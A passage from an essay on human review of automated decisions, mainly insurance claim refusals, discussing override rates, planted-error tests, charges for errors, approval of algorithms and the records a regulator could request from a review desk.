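Publishing figures on human review could make an institution consider how customers, regulators and reporters would react. An override rate is a poor figure to publish, because a manager could raise it by asking staff to overturn a few harmless cases. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the share of sound proposals that they overturn would be much more useful together. Figures on reversals after appeals have the same weakness as the 90 percent figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, since people who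 appeal are not typical. There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether publishing any of these figures changes how reviewers work.

Making an institution pay for successful appeals increases its share of the harm from wrong decisions. In the earlier example, careful review was worth its cost to the institution only if it bore about 11 percent of the $2,000 harm from each wrong decision. To reach that share, it would have to pay about $10,700 per successful appeal if 2 percent of wrong decisions are successfully appealed, or about $2,100 if 10 percent are.

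Large payments would give the insurer a reason to obstruct appeals or settle them quietly before a ruling. A regulator could instead use an independent audit of a random sample to estimate the errors across all decisions, and charge the insurer for each one. Because this would not depend on customers appealing, about $215 per estimated error would be enough to make careful review worth its cost. The insurer should take the charge from the claims office's budget in the same quarter, so that the manager who saved on review also pays for the errors.

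### Replacing the reviewer

Green proposes that an agency should need public approval before it adopts an algorithm. The proposal's best feature is its timing, because an agency has a reason to test its reviewers while it still needs permission, and a reason to avoid testing them once it has bought the software.

Approval before adoption can also become a formality. The vendor may supply the study, and councillors may lack the time or skill to question it. Conditions also change after approval, as they did at the software company that doubled its output, so approval should expire after a fixed time or when the number of files per reviewer rises by, say, a quarter. Councils don't vote on private insurers' software, so a state insurance regulator would have to approve it.

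The other option is to openly let the software decide and give customers a strong right of appeal. In the earlier example, this left fewer wrong decisions than careful review of everything, at a tenth of the cost, but most people who received wrong decisions never appealed. An insurer could reach more of them by giving specific reasons for refusals, letting people appeal with one click, and automatically sending the largest refusals to a person.

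But staff who handle appeals are reviewers too. They would see the refusal and might lean towards it, as the second readers of mammograms leaned towards a recall, and a manager could rank them by how many appeals they reject. Replacing routine review therefore leaves an institution with fewer reviewers whose incentives it has to get right, but it does not remove the problem. The planted-error test would help an institution choose. If it shows that well-supported reviewers catch many errors and overturn few sound decisions, improving routine review is worth the money. Otherwise, open automation looks better.

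### What to ask a review desk for

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they offer a template for documenting how an institution arranges it. Their hospital example includes the time that radiologists have for reviewing the AI's output. An outsider also needs to know what the arrangement achieves. A regulator, reporter or customer's lawyer could ask one review desk for the following, covering the past year:

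- The number of files it decided each month and the paid hours spent reviewing them, with a note of any files that count as less than one.
- A picture of the reviewer's screen, and a list of what she can do without permission.
- The form on which her manager rates her, with any targets, and the name of the unit that sets her pay.
- The log of decisions, with time stamps and each reviewer's overrides.
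- The results of tests with planted errors, including the kinds of error, the share caught, the share of sound proposals overturned and the number of plants that reviewers recognized.
- The results of the last blind re-review of a random sample of agreements, with the name of whoever drew the sample and the number of files missing.
- The number of appeals, how many succeeded or ended in a settlement, and whose budget paid.
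- The minutes that record what the office changed after the worst of these results.

Suppose an office's 14 reviewers each work 140 hours a month and together review 40,000 proposed refusals, which gives them just under three minutes per file. They override 1 percent of the refusals and catch 24 of 200 planted errors, or 12 percent. A blind re-review finds mistakes in 44 of 1,000 refusals they agreed with, and at that rate the office sends out roughly 1,760 wrong refusals a month. Spending fifteen minutes on each file would take 10,000 hours a month, about five times the 1,960 the office pays for. The rating form would help show whether more hours would be enough or whether reviewers would still have a reason to agree.

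Most offices could not supply the whole list because they have never run the tests. Every office should have the number of files and the paid hours, since it has to pay its staff. A very short paid time per file can rule out careful review, as Cigna's 1.2 seconds did, but a long one would not prove that reviewers used the time.
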